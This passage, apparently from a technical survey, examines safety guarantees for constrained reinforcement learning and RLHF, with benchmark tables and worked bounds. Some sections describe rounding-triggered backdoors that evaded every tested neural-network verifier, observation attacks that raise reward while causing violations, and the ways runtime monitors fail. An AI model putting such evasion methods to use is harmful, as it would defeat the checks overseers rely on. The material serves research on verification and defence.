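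$\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\rho_k$ describes how often the current policy $\pi_k$ visits each state, with later visits discounted. The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the increase in expected future cost if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi_k$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi_k$ throughout. The last condition limits the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this formula, $\delta$ is the largest policy change allowed, not the probability that a bound is wrong.

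The first condition only predicts the new policy's cost. The worst-case error of this prediction follows in four steps:

1. The exact change in cost is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ times the average advantage over the states that the *new* policy visits. The agent only has data on the states that the old policy visits, so it uses those.
2. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. Using the wrong states then causes an error of at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ times the total difference between the two sets of visit frequencies.
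3. If the policies choose different actions with average probability $D$, that difference is at most $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}D$, because a single different action can change every later state.
4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives $D\le\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

Multiplying these factors gives the theorem:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

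With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the excess can be about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. The usual limit in benchmarks is 25. If the new policy's choice of action in just one state adds 0.1 unsafe steps to the expected future cost, the theorem allows a cost of $25+140=165$. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. The theorem therefore adds nothing to this trivial bound once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.054. To keep the excess below 1, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0007 in every state, including states the agent has rarely visited.

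Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that accounts for the possible error in the constraint. With this update, if the first policy is safe, every later policy is safe too. They did not use it because its steps would be too small for discount factors close to 1.

### What separates the theorem from the code

The theorem assumes exact updates, but in practice CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the difference between policies. It then shortens the step until sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If a bad step has left no acceptable update, CPO temporarily updates the policy only to lower the cost. As a safety margin against approximation errors, Achiam and colleagues add the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to each step's cost.

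The program must also estimate $J_C(\pi_k)$ and the advantages from a limited number of episodes. The theorem assumes these values are known, so it has no confidence level. A batch of lucky episodes can make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

Another gap is that the theorem limits discounted cost, whereas benchmarks usually report the undiscounted total per episode. At $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step in the second half of a 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of only 0.65. Its undiscounted total is 500, which is 20 times the usual limit of 25.

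Finally, papers usually average results over several training runs, each with a different random seed. If five runs produce policies with costs of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 80, the average is 24. The algorithm then appears to meet a limit of 25, but an operator who trains one policy could get the one with a cost of 80.

Averages over episodes also hide differences between them. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) examined 1,200 episodes from six PPO-Lagrangian runs on a simulated driving task. Costs exceeded the limit in 20.8% of episodes, and in most of those (13.2% of all episodes) they were more than four times the limit.

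### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

In the first experiments with CPO, Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated robots to run in circles or collect apples while avoiding bombs, with five or ten seeds per task. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update often overcorrected or undercorrected, and in one task its cost spiked when the robot learned to run.

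A larger test reversed the ranking. In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compared algorithms on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments with three seeds each. The figures below are relative to PPO without a constraint.

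| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the constraint violation but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but well over half of the violation remained. Joshua Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper, also co-wrote this comparison, which describes the result as surprising.

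*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the collection and tested more algorithms, with a cost limit of 25 and at least three seeds. The table shows the number of tasks on which average cost exceeded the limit. FOCOPS solves a problem similar to CPO's with simpler updates.

| Algorithm | Navigation tasks over the limit | Speed-limit tasks over the limit | Average navigation reward relative to PPO |
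|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 of 20 | 1 of 6 | 36% |
| PPO with a PID penalty | 11 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 30% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 of 20 | 2 of 6 | 64% |
| CPO | 12 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 67% |
| FOCOPS | 13 of 20 | 1 of 6 | 35% |

The algorithms learned to obey speed limits more easily than to avoid randomly placed hazards. Some of the navigation violations were large. CPO's average cost was about 100 when a four-legged robot had to press buttons, and PPO-Lagrangian's was 64 when the same robot ran in circles. On other tasks, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit but earned almost no reward, so the robot was safe largely because it had not learned the task.

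Ji and colleagues report that strongly unsafe policies were less frequent during training with the PID penalty than with the ordinary penalty. But among the final policies in the table, the PID version exceeded the limit on more navigation tasks than the ordinary version did.

Whether an algorithm keeps its constraint can depend on the implementation. On a task in which a simple robot must reach goals, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of about 38 in Ji and colleagues' implementation and 19 in an older one. Both had the same cost limit, but only the older implementation met it.

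### Results from 2026

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used a much faster simulator to run a more thorough comparison. They trained each algorithm for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. They averaged the cost of each final policy over 128 episodes. The comparison does not include CPO itself.

| Algorithm | Task versions within the limit | Highest average cost | Best reward within the limit |
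|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 3 of 24 | 1,245 | 2 times |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 of 24 | 418 | 1 time |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 of 24 | 25.3 | 2 times |
| PPO with a PID penalty | 19 of 24 | 26.5 | 1 time |
| PPO-Sauté (adds the remaining cost budget to the state) | 6 of 24 | 481 | 1 time |
| P3O (raises the penalty after violations) | 17 of 24 | 29.0 | 8 times |
| FOCOPS | 20 of 24 | 32.5 | 6 times |
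| CRPO (switches between raising reward and lowering cost) | 14 of 24 | 36.3 | 3 times |

Counting the task versions within the limit exaggerates some differences. The PID penalty exceeded the limit five times, but never by more than 1.5. An adaptive penalty steers the cost towards the limit, so the final average is often just above or just below it. A developer who needs the cost to stay below 25 should therefore train with a lower limit.

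On two tasks in the ProSh experiments, PPO-Sauté was the only algorithm that reliably stayed within the budget, but in experiments by Tomilin and colleagues it mostly failed to stay within the limit. They attribute much of this to the setting that controls how the algorithm discounts its budget. With a different value, it satisfied the constraint on all three tasks they checked, but its reward was negative on two of them.

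Satisfying the constraints often reduced reward. At the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian earned between 41% and 109% of the reward of unconstrained PPO. At the hardest level, it stayed within the limit on all eight tasks but earned only between 0% and 51%. The table gives average reward, then average cost, for five tasks at the hardest level.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
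| Reach goals among hazards | 25.7; 193 | 7.0; 18.8 | 63.6; 26.6 |
| Push a block to a moving goal | 49.5; 461 | 5.8; 24.9 | 40.8; 24.3 |
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 206; 106 | 18.5; 23.1 | 125; 24.2 |
| Walk on six legs without using four of the feet | 15.6; 136 | 0.0; 1.4 | 0.0; 1.3 |
| Run as a humanoid under a speed limit | 2,583; 607 | 844; 14.5 | 79; 4.5 |

FOCOPS earned seven times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on the block-pushing task at nearly the same cost, so some of PPO-Lagrangian's loss of reward was avoidable. Tuning PPO-Lagrangian to limit each policy update more tightly also raised its reward from 25 to 81 on the easiest version of that task, while its cost stayed near 25. On the six-legged walking task, however, agents trained with either algorithm met the cost limit by barely moving.

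An algorithm can also violate a constraint during training even if its final policy satisfies it. Tomilin and colleagues measured violations during training for four algorithms at the easiest level. On the humanoid speed-limit task, all four finished within the limit, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout. P3O exceeded it by an average of more than 25 over training. The PID penalty led to less violation than the ordinary penalty on every task where either broke the limit, which supports the earlier analysis of oscillations.

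They also tested how many seeds a comparison needs. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the mean in each direction, compared with 22% for five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The 2019 and 2023 rankings are therefore less certain than they appear in a table of averages.

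Learning from camera images was harder still. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned a useful policy, with or without a constraint. On the other three, the constrained algorithms lost reward and did not reliably stay within the limit.

### What a limit of 25 means, and tests on real robots

Even an algorithm that always met these limits would not be safe enough for a delivery drone, because a limit of 25 allows a robot to be unsafe for 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) points out that a car can crash in a single step. Some researchers now test stricter limits. *SGPC* (2026) uses limits of 25, 15 and 5, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero and reports a probability of safety.

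All the benchmark results above come from simulators. Ji and colleagues leave transferring policies to physical robots for future work, and so does *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes another controller for the penalty weight. The Crazyflie flights by Mestres and colleagues are one hardware test of a policy trained under a safety constraint, but a few successful flights cannot establish a low failure rate.

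## What breaks a guarantee outside the model in which it was proved?

Every proof so far is about a model of the agent and its environment. If the real drone breaks one of the model's assumptions, the proof is still correct, but the bound no longer applies to the drone.

### Sensors that misreport the state

Most of the methods above assume that the agent knows its state, but a real drone has to estimate its state from cameras and other sensors. If the vision system labels a glass wall as open sky, a shield that keeps the drone out of cells marked "building" will let it fly into the wall.

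A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes this problem in the model. In state $s$, the agent receives observation $o$ with probability $Z(o\mid s)$. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the drone's belief gives a 5% probability that there is a building in the cell ahead, and its camera reports "clear" for 98% of clear cells and 4% of building cells. After one "clear" report, the probability of a building falls to about 0.2%.

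The 4% is itself an estimate from data. If the data show only that the miss rate lies between 1% and 10%, the probability of a building lies between 0.05% and 0.5%. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield that allows for this uncertainty. They assume known dynamics and finitely many states and observations:

1. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for every $Z(o\mid s)$ from labelled data. By the union bound, all the intervals are correct with confidence $\lambda$.
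2. During operation, keep an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each state. Together the limits enclose every belief that fits the intervals and the observations so far.
3. Start from a shield designed for an agent that knows its state. Allow an action only if, under every enclosed belief, this shield would allow it with probability at least $\beta$.

If every action the original shield allows keeps the agent in a safe set with probability at least $g$, then each step under the new shield keeps it there with probability at least $\beta g$. So with confidence $\lambda$, the agent stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta g)^H$.

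With $\beta=0.95$ and $g=1$, this bound falls to 36% after 20 steps and practically zero after 600. To guarantee 99% safety over a 600-step flight, $\beta$ would have to be at least 0.99998.

One test modeled an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a taxiway, with error rates from a real vision network. The original shield had $g=1$, so with perfect perception the aircraft would never have left the safe set. The table gives the results of 200 runs of 20 steps, with each shield at its lowest failure rate.

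| Shield | Failed | Stuck, with every action blocked | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| One belief, with error rates treated as exact | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All beliefs that fit the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Allowing for uncertain error rates helped, but a quarter of the runs still failed. The computation was also too slow for models with 82 and 344 states.

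*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision network that outputs a set of possible states, calibrated to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. But the calibration images came from an unshielded agent that acted at random. A shielded agent visits different states and sees different images, so the paper leaves a safety guarantee for the combined system to future work. The intervals of Scarbro and Mangal don't have this problem, because $Z(o\mid s)$ does not depend on how often the agent visits $s$.

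Fog or a scratched lens can change $Z$ and invalidate both methods. A POMDP also assumes that, given the states, errors in successive images are independent. If a camera has a 1% chance of missing a building in each image, independently of the other images, it misses the same building three times in a row with probability one in a million. But if the misses occur because 1% of buildings have glass façades that the camera never detects, that probability stays at 1% however many images it takes.

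### Attackers who change the observations

An attacker can choose the errors that do the most damage. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots using PPO with a PID penalty. They then altered only the policy's observations, changing each value by at most $\varepsilon$. They searched for observations that would make the policy choose actions with a high predicted cost in one attack and a high predicted reward in another.

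An attacker can make an agent unsafe by raising the reward it earns, because any policy that earns more than the best safe policy is by definition unsafe. Liu and colleagues also prove that, when unsafe policies can earn more and the agent can switch between policies, the best safe policy uses up its whole cost limit, so any extra cost would exceed the limit.

The table shows average reward, then average cost, for a simulated car that must drive fast without crossing two boundaries or breaking a speed limit. Here $\varepsilon$ was 0.05.

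| Training | No attack | Cost attack | Reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 561; 0.2 | 625; 184 | 625; 184 |
| With random noise in the observations | 557; 0 | 584; 184 | 583; 184 |
| Against the cost attack | 506; 0 | 553; 0 | 549; 0.02 |

An operator monitoring only the reward would have thought the attacked car was doing better than usual. Training with random noise did not help. Training against the attack almost eliminated violations but reduced the normal reward by a tenth.

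In theory, a policy that stays within its cost limit under the strongest possible cost attack is safe against every attack of the same size. But the program searches for attacks using learned cost predictions, so it may miss the strongest one. On a drone task, a policy trained against the cost attack had a cost of 3.0 under that attack but 13.5 under the reward attack.

Liu and colleagues also derive a bound that does not depend on finding the strongest attack. Suppose an attack can change the policy's choice of action with probability at most $x$ in any state. If each step costs at most 1, the expected discounted cost exceeds its limit by at most

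$$2x\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma x}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p_{\max}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. At $\gamma=0.99$, keeping the excess below 1 requires $x$ to be below about 1 in 20,000.

Certified defences give guarantees against every attack up to a stated size. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation, so that small changes by an attacker are hard to distinguish from the noise. Let $B$ be the size of the whole attack, the square root of the sum of its squared changes over an episode. The method bounds the distribution of total reward under any such attack. If we count each violation as a reward of −1, the same bound applies to safety. A noisy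 policy with violation probability $p$ when nobody attacks then has a violation probability under attack of at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A risk of 1% can rise to 3.4% when $B$ is half of $\sigma$, to 9.2% when they are equal and to 37% when $B$ is twice $\sigma$.

Long episodes weaken the protection. An attacker who changes one sensor value by 0.05 at each of 600 steps has $B=0.05\sqrt{600}\approx1.2$. Keeping the bound at 9.2% then requires noise about 25 times as large as each change, and the policy must still fly safely with that much noise.

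Most of this work certifies reward. *CROP* (2021) gives lower bounds on the average or a percentile of total reward under attack, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to withstand larger attacks. A lower bound on reward does not ensure that the constraints are satisfied, since the attacks on the simulated car raised its reward while causing a constraint cost equivalent to 184 violations.

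### Verifiers that approve false claims

Computers round numbers during calculations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1 in both. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's results for a network. They also constructed networks for which another verifier gave false results.

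Many verifiers now round their bounds outwards so that the bounds hold for a network computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network also rounds its results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like the one above in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each sum triggered a backdoor that changed the network's answers. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was 0.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten, because the batch size changed the order of addition. All eight verifiers they tested missed at least two of the five backdoors.

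Szász and colleagues built these networks to deceive. Ordinary rounding differences are usually tiny, so a proof with some margin will often still hold. The danger is greater when the operator gets a network from someone untrustworthy. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of operations in the deployed system and making the verifier follow them exactly. Software libraries that guarantee reproducible results exist, but *TAO* (2025) notes that they run more slowly and take more engineering effort.

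Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) planted 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the 2025 competition included a benchmark of this kind.

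A proof certificate lets a small, separate program check the verifier's answer. To check a counterexample, the program only has to run the network on it. To prove that no counterexample exists, the verifier records a tree in which each branching point splits the problem into cases and each leaf contains numbers that prove its case impossible (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025).

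The earlier proof that the two-neuron network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ never exceeds 0.6 is an example. Its tree splits at $x=0$, and only the case $x\ge0$ needs a calculation. Let $b$ be the second neuron's output, so that $y=x-b$, $b\ge0$ and $b\ge2x-1$. The leaf for this case stores a weight of ½ for each of the two inequalities for $b$. The checker multiplies them by these weights and adds them to get $b\ge x-\tfrac12$, and therefore $y\le\tfrac12$. The checker needs only arithmetic and does not depend on how the verifier found the weights.

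*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this approach for Marabou, one of the verifiers in which SoundnessBench found bugs. The checker must also be reliable, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first one formally proved correct. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) adds a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format for an independent checker. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases, but only a handful of verifiers produce proofs at all. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) identifies size as another obstacle, since the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The proofs also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, so checking them catches a verifier's bugs but not a backdoor that depends on rounding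 in the deployed network.

### Delays and inaccurate simulators

A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in 10 metres. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for the 0.2 seconds between the sensor reading and the start of braking, it needs 12.9 metres, so a shield that ignores the delay will sometimes brake too late.

Violations can also go undetected between checks. At 15 metres per second and five checks per second, the drone moves three metres from one check to the next, so it can cut across a corner of the one-metre buffer unnoticed. Every point on its path is within 1.5 metres of a checked position, so widening the buffer by 1.5 metres during checks catches every such crossing, though it also causes false alarms.

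A simulator can be wrong about the machine in ways that more simulated data will not reveal. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with a valid certificate for a simple two-variable system, then added a small random push to the dynamics from step 100 onwards. An automated solver found a state in which the certificate's condition no longer held, so the certificate no longer proved the system safe. The system still stayed in its safe region in all of a million runs.

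Engineers can treat the simulator's error as another disturbance in the proof, like wind. If the simulator predicts braking at 5 metres per second squared but test flights sometimes achieve only 4.2, they can recompute the safe set with 4. The new proof holds until a heavier parcel or a weak battery pushes the braking below 4.

For models with transition probabilities, the earlier bound $T\eta$ for small policy changes also applies to simulator errors, if $\eta$ limits the difference between the simulated and real transition probabilities at each step. For a 600-step flight, the bound guarantees that the risks differ by at most 1 percentage point only if $\eta$ is at most 1 in 60,000.

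### Harm that no constraint forbids

A policy can satisfy every written constraint and still do harm. Suppose a drone can take two routes that stay out of the buffer around buildings. One follows a canal, and the other passes low over a schoolyard and saves 20 seconds. If no constraint mentions people on the ground, both routes satisfy the constraints and the agent chooses the faster one, over the schoolyard. Every method described so far would certify its policy as safe. The drone accidents mentioned at the beginning included collisions with a cable and a construction crane, which a rule about buildings would not forbid.

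Consistency checks don't find missing constraints, and a better learning algorithm can make the problem worse by finding more high-reward shortcuts that the rules allow. Someone has to notice the omission, or the agent has to learn the constraint from people who follow it.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method that infers constraints from detours. If an expert pilot flies around a field when a straight line would have been faster, something on the straight line must be forbidden. By comparing many such cases, the method identifies areas that are certainly off limits. It requires knowing the dynamics and the pilot's cost function, such as flight time, so the inference is wrong if the pilot took the detour for some other reason, such as the view.

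*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) notes that demonstrations rarely identify a unique set of constraints. For example, a pilot who never flies over a schoolyard may be trying to avoid endangering children or to prevent noise complaints.

### Mixtures of safe demonstrations

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid having to choose among the possible constraint sets. They assume that demonstrators satisfy the same constraints but pursue different goals, and that both the constraints and the goals are unknown. Each constraint limits an expected total cost, which is a weighted sum of known features, such as seconds spent over a park or near a road. The weights and limits are unknown.

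The expected cost of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of their expected costs. If every demonstrated policy is within the limits, so is every mixture of them, even if the agent isn't given the limits. Because the expected cost depends only on the expected features, any other policy with the same expected features as a mixture is also within the limits.

For example, suppose three pilots have the following averages per flight.

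| Policy | Seconds over the park | Seconds near the road |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 4 | 0 |
| Pilot B | 0 | 6 |
| Pilot C | 0 | 0 |
| New policy 1 | 1 | 3 |
| New policy 2 | 3 | 3 |

New policy 1 matches a mixture that uses A a quarter of the time, B half the time and C a quarter of the time, so it is safe. New policy 2 matches no mixture. It might be safe, but the demonstrations also fit a rule that would forbid it, in which three times the seconds over the park plus twice the seconds near the road may not exceed 12. Pilots A and B reach exactly 12, and policy 2 reaches 15. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every policy outside the set of mixtures, some constraints fit all the demonstrations and forbid that policy, so no method can safely allow more policies without further assumptions.

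In a simulated road junction, the method learned constraints from demonstrations of cars turning left or right, then had to drive a car straight on. It never chose an unsafe policy, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. When it found no policy within the learned constraints, the car waited before the junction. Agents that instead inferred a reward from the demonstrations usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

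The guarantee has four main limits:

- **The demonstrations must be safe.** If pilot A was breaking the rules, the agent may do so too.
- **The features must include everything that matters.** If they don't include the time of day, a policy that flies over houses at 3 a.m. looks the same as one that does so at noon.
- **The costs must be linear in the features.** Suppose the only feature is the drone's position, and the pilots pass a tree on the left and on the right. A drone that flies straight into the tree has the same average position as a mixture of the two.
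- **The constraints must limit expected costs.** Take a limit of 5 on the average cost of the worst 10% of flights. A policy that always costs 5 satisfies it, and so does one that costs 10 in 5% of flights and nothing otherwise. If the agent chooses between them with equal probability, the worst 10% of flights cost 6.25 on average.

Estimating the features from recorded flights adds sampling error. For five constraints, ten features, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem requires about 5,000 recorded flights per demonstrator to keep the excess cost below 1 with 95% confidence, and about 500,000 to keep it below 0.1.

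### Monitoring assumptions during operation

An operator can also watch for failed assumptions while the drone flies. An anemometer can check whether gusts stay below 15 metres per second, and a second sensor can reveal some of the camera's mistakes. But *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that a monitor needs a formal specification of what to check. It therefore cannot detect when the drone violates a constraint that nobody wrote. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that some verified properties cannot be monitored directly. For instance, an operator cannot tell from a single flight whether the drone meets a risk limit of 1%.

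Cao and colleagues monitor a certificate $V$ through its central condition, that $V$ must not rise in expectation. Their method resembles a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that $V$ will rise. The gambler's wealth after $t$ steps is

$$M_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\Big(1+\lambda_k\big[V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)\big]\Big),$$

where the stake $\lambda_k$ depends only on past data and is at most $1/V(s_k)$, so that wealth never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, the gambler cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=5\%$, the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20.

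The choice of stake affects whether the alarm can sound before a crash. Always betting the maximum gives $M_t=V(s_t)/V(s_0)$. For a flight that starts with $V=0.01$, the alarm sounds when $V$ reaches 0.2. In the earlier street example, $V$ started at 0.06, so the alarm would require $V=1.2$. That certificate never exceeds 1, so the drone would hit the wall without an alarm. Cao and colleagues therefore increase the stake after recent rises in $V$ and stop betting when $V$ has been falling.

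The monitor was tested on a robot-arm policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Across 180 runs in total, the tests rotated the policy's commands, disabled small movements or pushed the arm. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The first setting in the table below lowers the alarm threshold early in a run, and the last one raises it.

| Alarm threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs in which the arm left its workspace |
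|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46.1% |
| Lower at the start | 27% | 10.6% |
| Constant | 10% | 22.2% |
| Higher at the start | 10% | 36.1% |

No fault-free run raised an alarm at the lowest threshold. But for a fleet making 6,000 flights a day, the guarantee at $\alpha=5\%$ allows an average of 300 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, the threshold must rise from 20 to 120,000. If wealth grows at a steady rate, reaching the higher threshold takes about four times as long.

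An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but it does not predict harm. In the system with the added push, 47% of runs raised an alarm although none became unsafe. Crashes can also happen without any alarm, because a valid certificate for a 1% risk still allows one flight in 100 to crash.

The monitor also needs time to collect evidence. In some runs with a strong push or rotated commands, the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the alarm could sound. On a drone, a monitor that needs 40 checks and makes five per second would take eight seconds to react. At 15 metres per second, the drone would travel 120 metres in that time and another 22.5 metres while braking.

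## Can such guarantees be given for language-model agents?

Many AI agents are now language models that act through tools. The model reads a request, writes a command that searches a database or sends an email, reads the result and writes the next command. Like the drone, it has a policy, but most of the drone's guarantees relied on knowledge of its surroundings, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a language model's surroundings.

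To compute a shield, engineers need to know what can happen after each action and how likely each outcome is. For a language-model agent, nobody knows how likely a customer is to reply angrily or a web page is to contain a planted instruction. There are also too many states to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible texts of 1,000 words. Harm is also harder to define than it is for a robot. A program can check whether a drone is within a metre of a wall, but whether medical advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next.

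Some researchers train a network to score harm and keep the agent's average score below a limit. Others apply formal rules to the agent's tool calls but don't check its text.

### Training under a limit on learned cost

Developers often adapt language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training raises the score that this network gives. A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, although the two often conflict. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated them and treated the problem as a constrained MDP:

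1. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They also rank answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model $R$ learns the helpfulness rankings. A cost model $C$ learns the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful answers tend to score above 0 and harmless ones below.
3. Training maximises the expected reward while keeping $\mathbb{E}[C]+d\le0$, where $d$ adjusts how strict the limit is. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of the penalty, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

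Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require $C\le0$ for every answer to every prompt. They limited the average of $C$ instead because the stricter rule is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small language model, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on a set of evaluation prompts. The adjustable penalty weight balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. These results are empirical, and the method does not bound the probability of a harmful answer.

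The cost model also makes mistakes. In the third round, it correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe, and it identified the more harmful of two answers 74% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that the crowdworkers who labeled the data agreed about safety in only 67% of cases.

### A safety test for the learned score

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applies the earlier three-step Seldonian design to this procedure and reserves $n$ prompts for testing the candidate. During training, the limit applies to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost,

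$$\bar C+\Big(\frac{4\,t_B}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2\,t_n}{\sqrt n}\Big)s\;\le\;\tau,$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores, $B$ is the number of prompts in each training batch, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are quantiles of Student's t-distribution. The factors 4 and 2 make the candidate more likely to pass the test and have no role in the guarantee. The candidate then answers the $n$ reserved prompts, and the program computes an upper bound on its expected cost:

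$$U=\bar C+\frac{t_n\,s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The candidate passes if $U\le\tau$. (The published pseudocode compares $U$ with 0 instead of $\tau$, so the proof covers a negative $\tau$ only after this correction.)

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm does not return a model whose expected learned cost exceeds $\tau$. As before, the t-test makes this guarantee approximate. The theorem also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This assumption fails when users rephrase requests to evade the model's refusals.

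In the main experiment, $\delta$ was 10% and $\tau$ was 0. None of 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters returned an unsafe model by this definition. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just inside the permitted 10%. However, the trials resampled their training data from a common pool, so they may not have been independent. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model. A second experiment used HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to train one model each at five thresholds. The HC-RLHF models met all five, while the Safe RLHF models missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

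### What a bound on the learned cost means

Sampling error is a minor problem here. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and $\delta=10\%$, the bound $U$ is only 0.1 above the average score. The larger problem is how the score relates to harm, which the theorem does not address.

One weakness is that the limit applies only to the average cost. If 95% of answers score −10 and 5% score +20, the expected cost is −8.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the model scores one answer in 20 as harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor called RAD, which replaces the limit on the average with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

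The zero point is also arbitrary in HC-RLHF. Its cost model learns only from comparisons, through the formula

$$\Pr(y\text{ is more harmful than }y')=\sigma\big(C(x,y)-C(x,y')\big),$$

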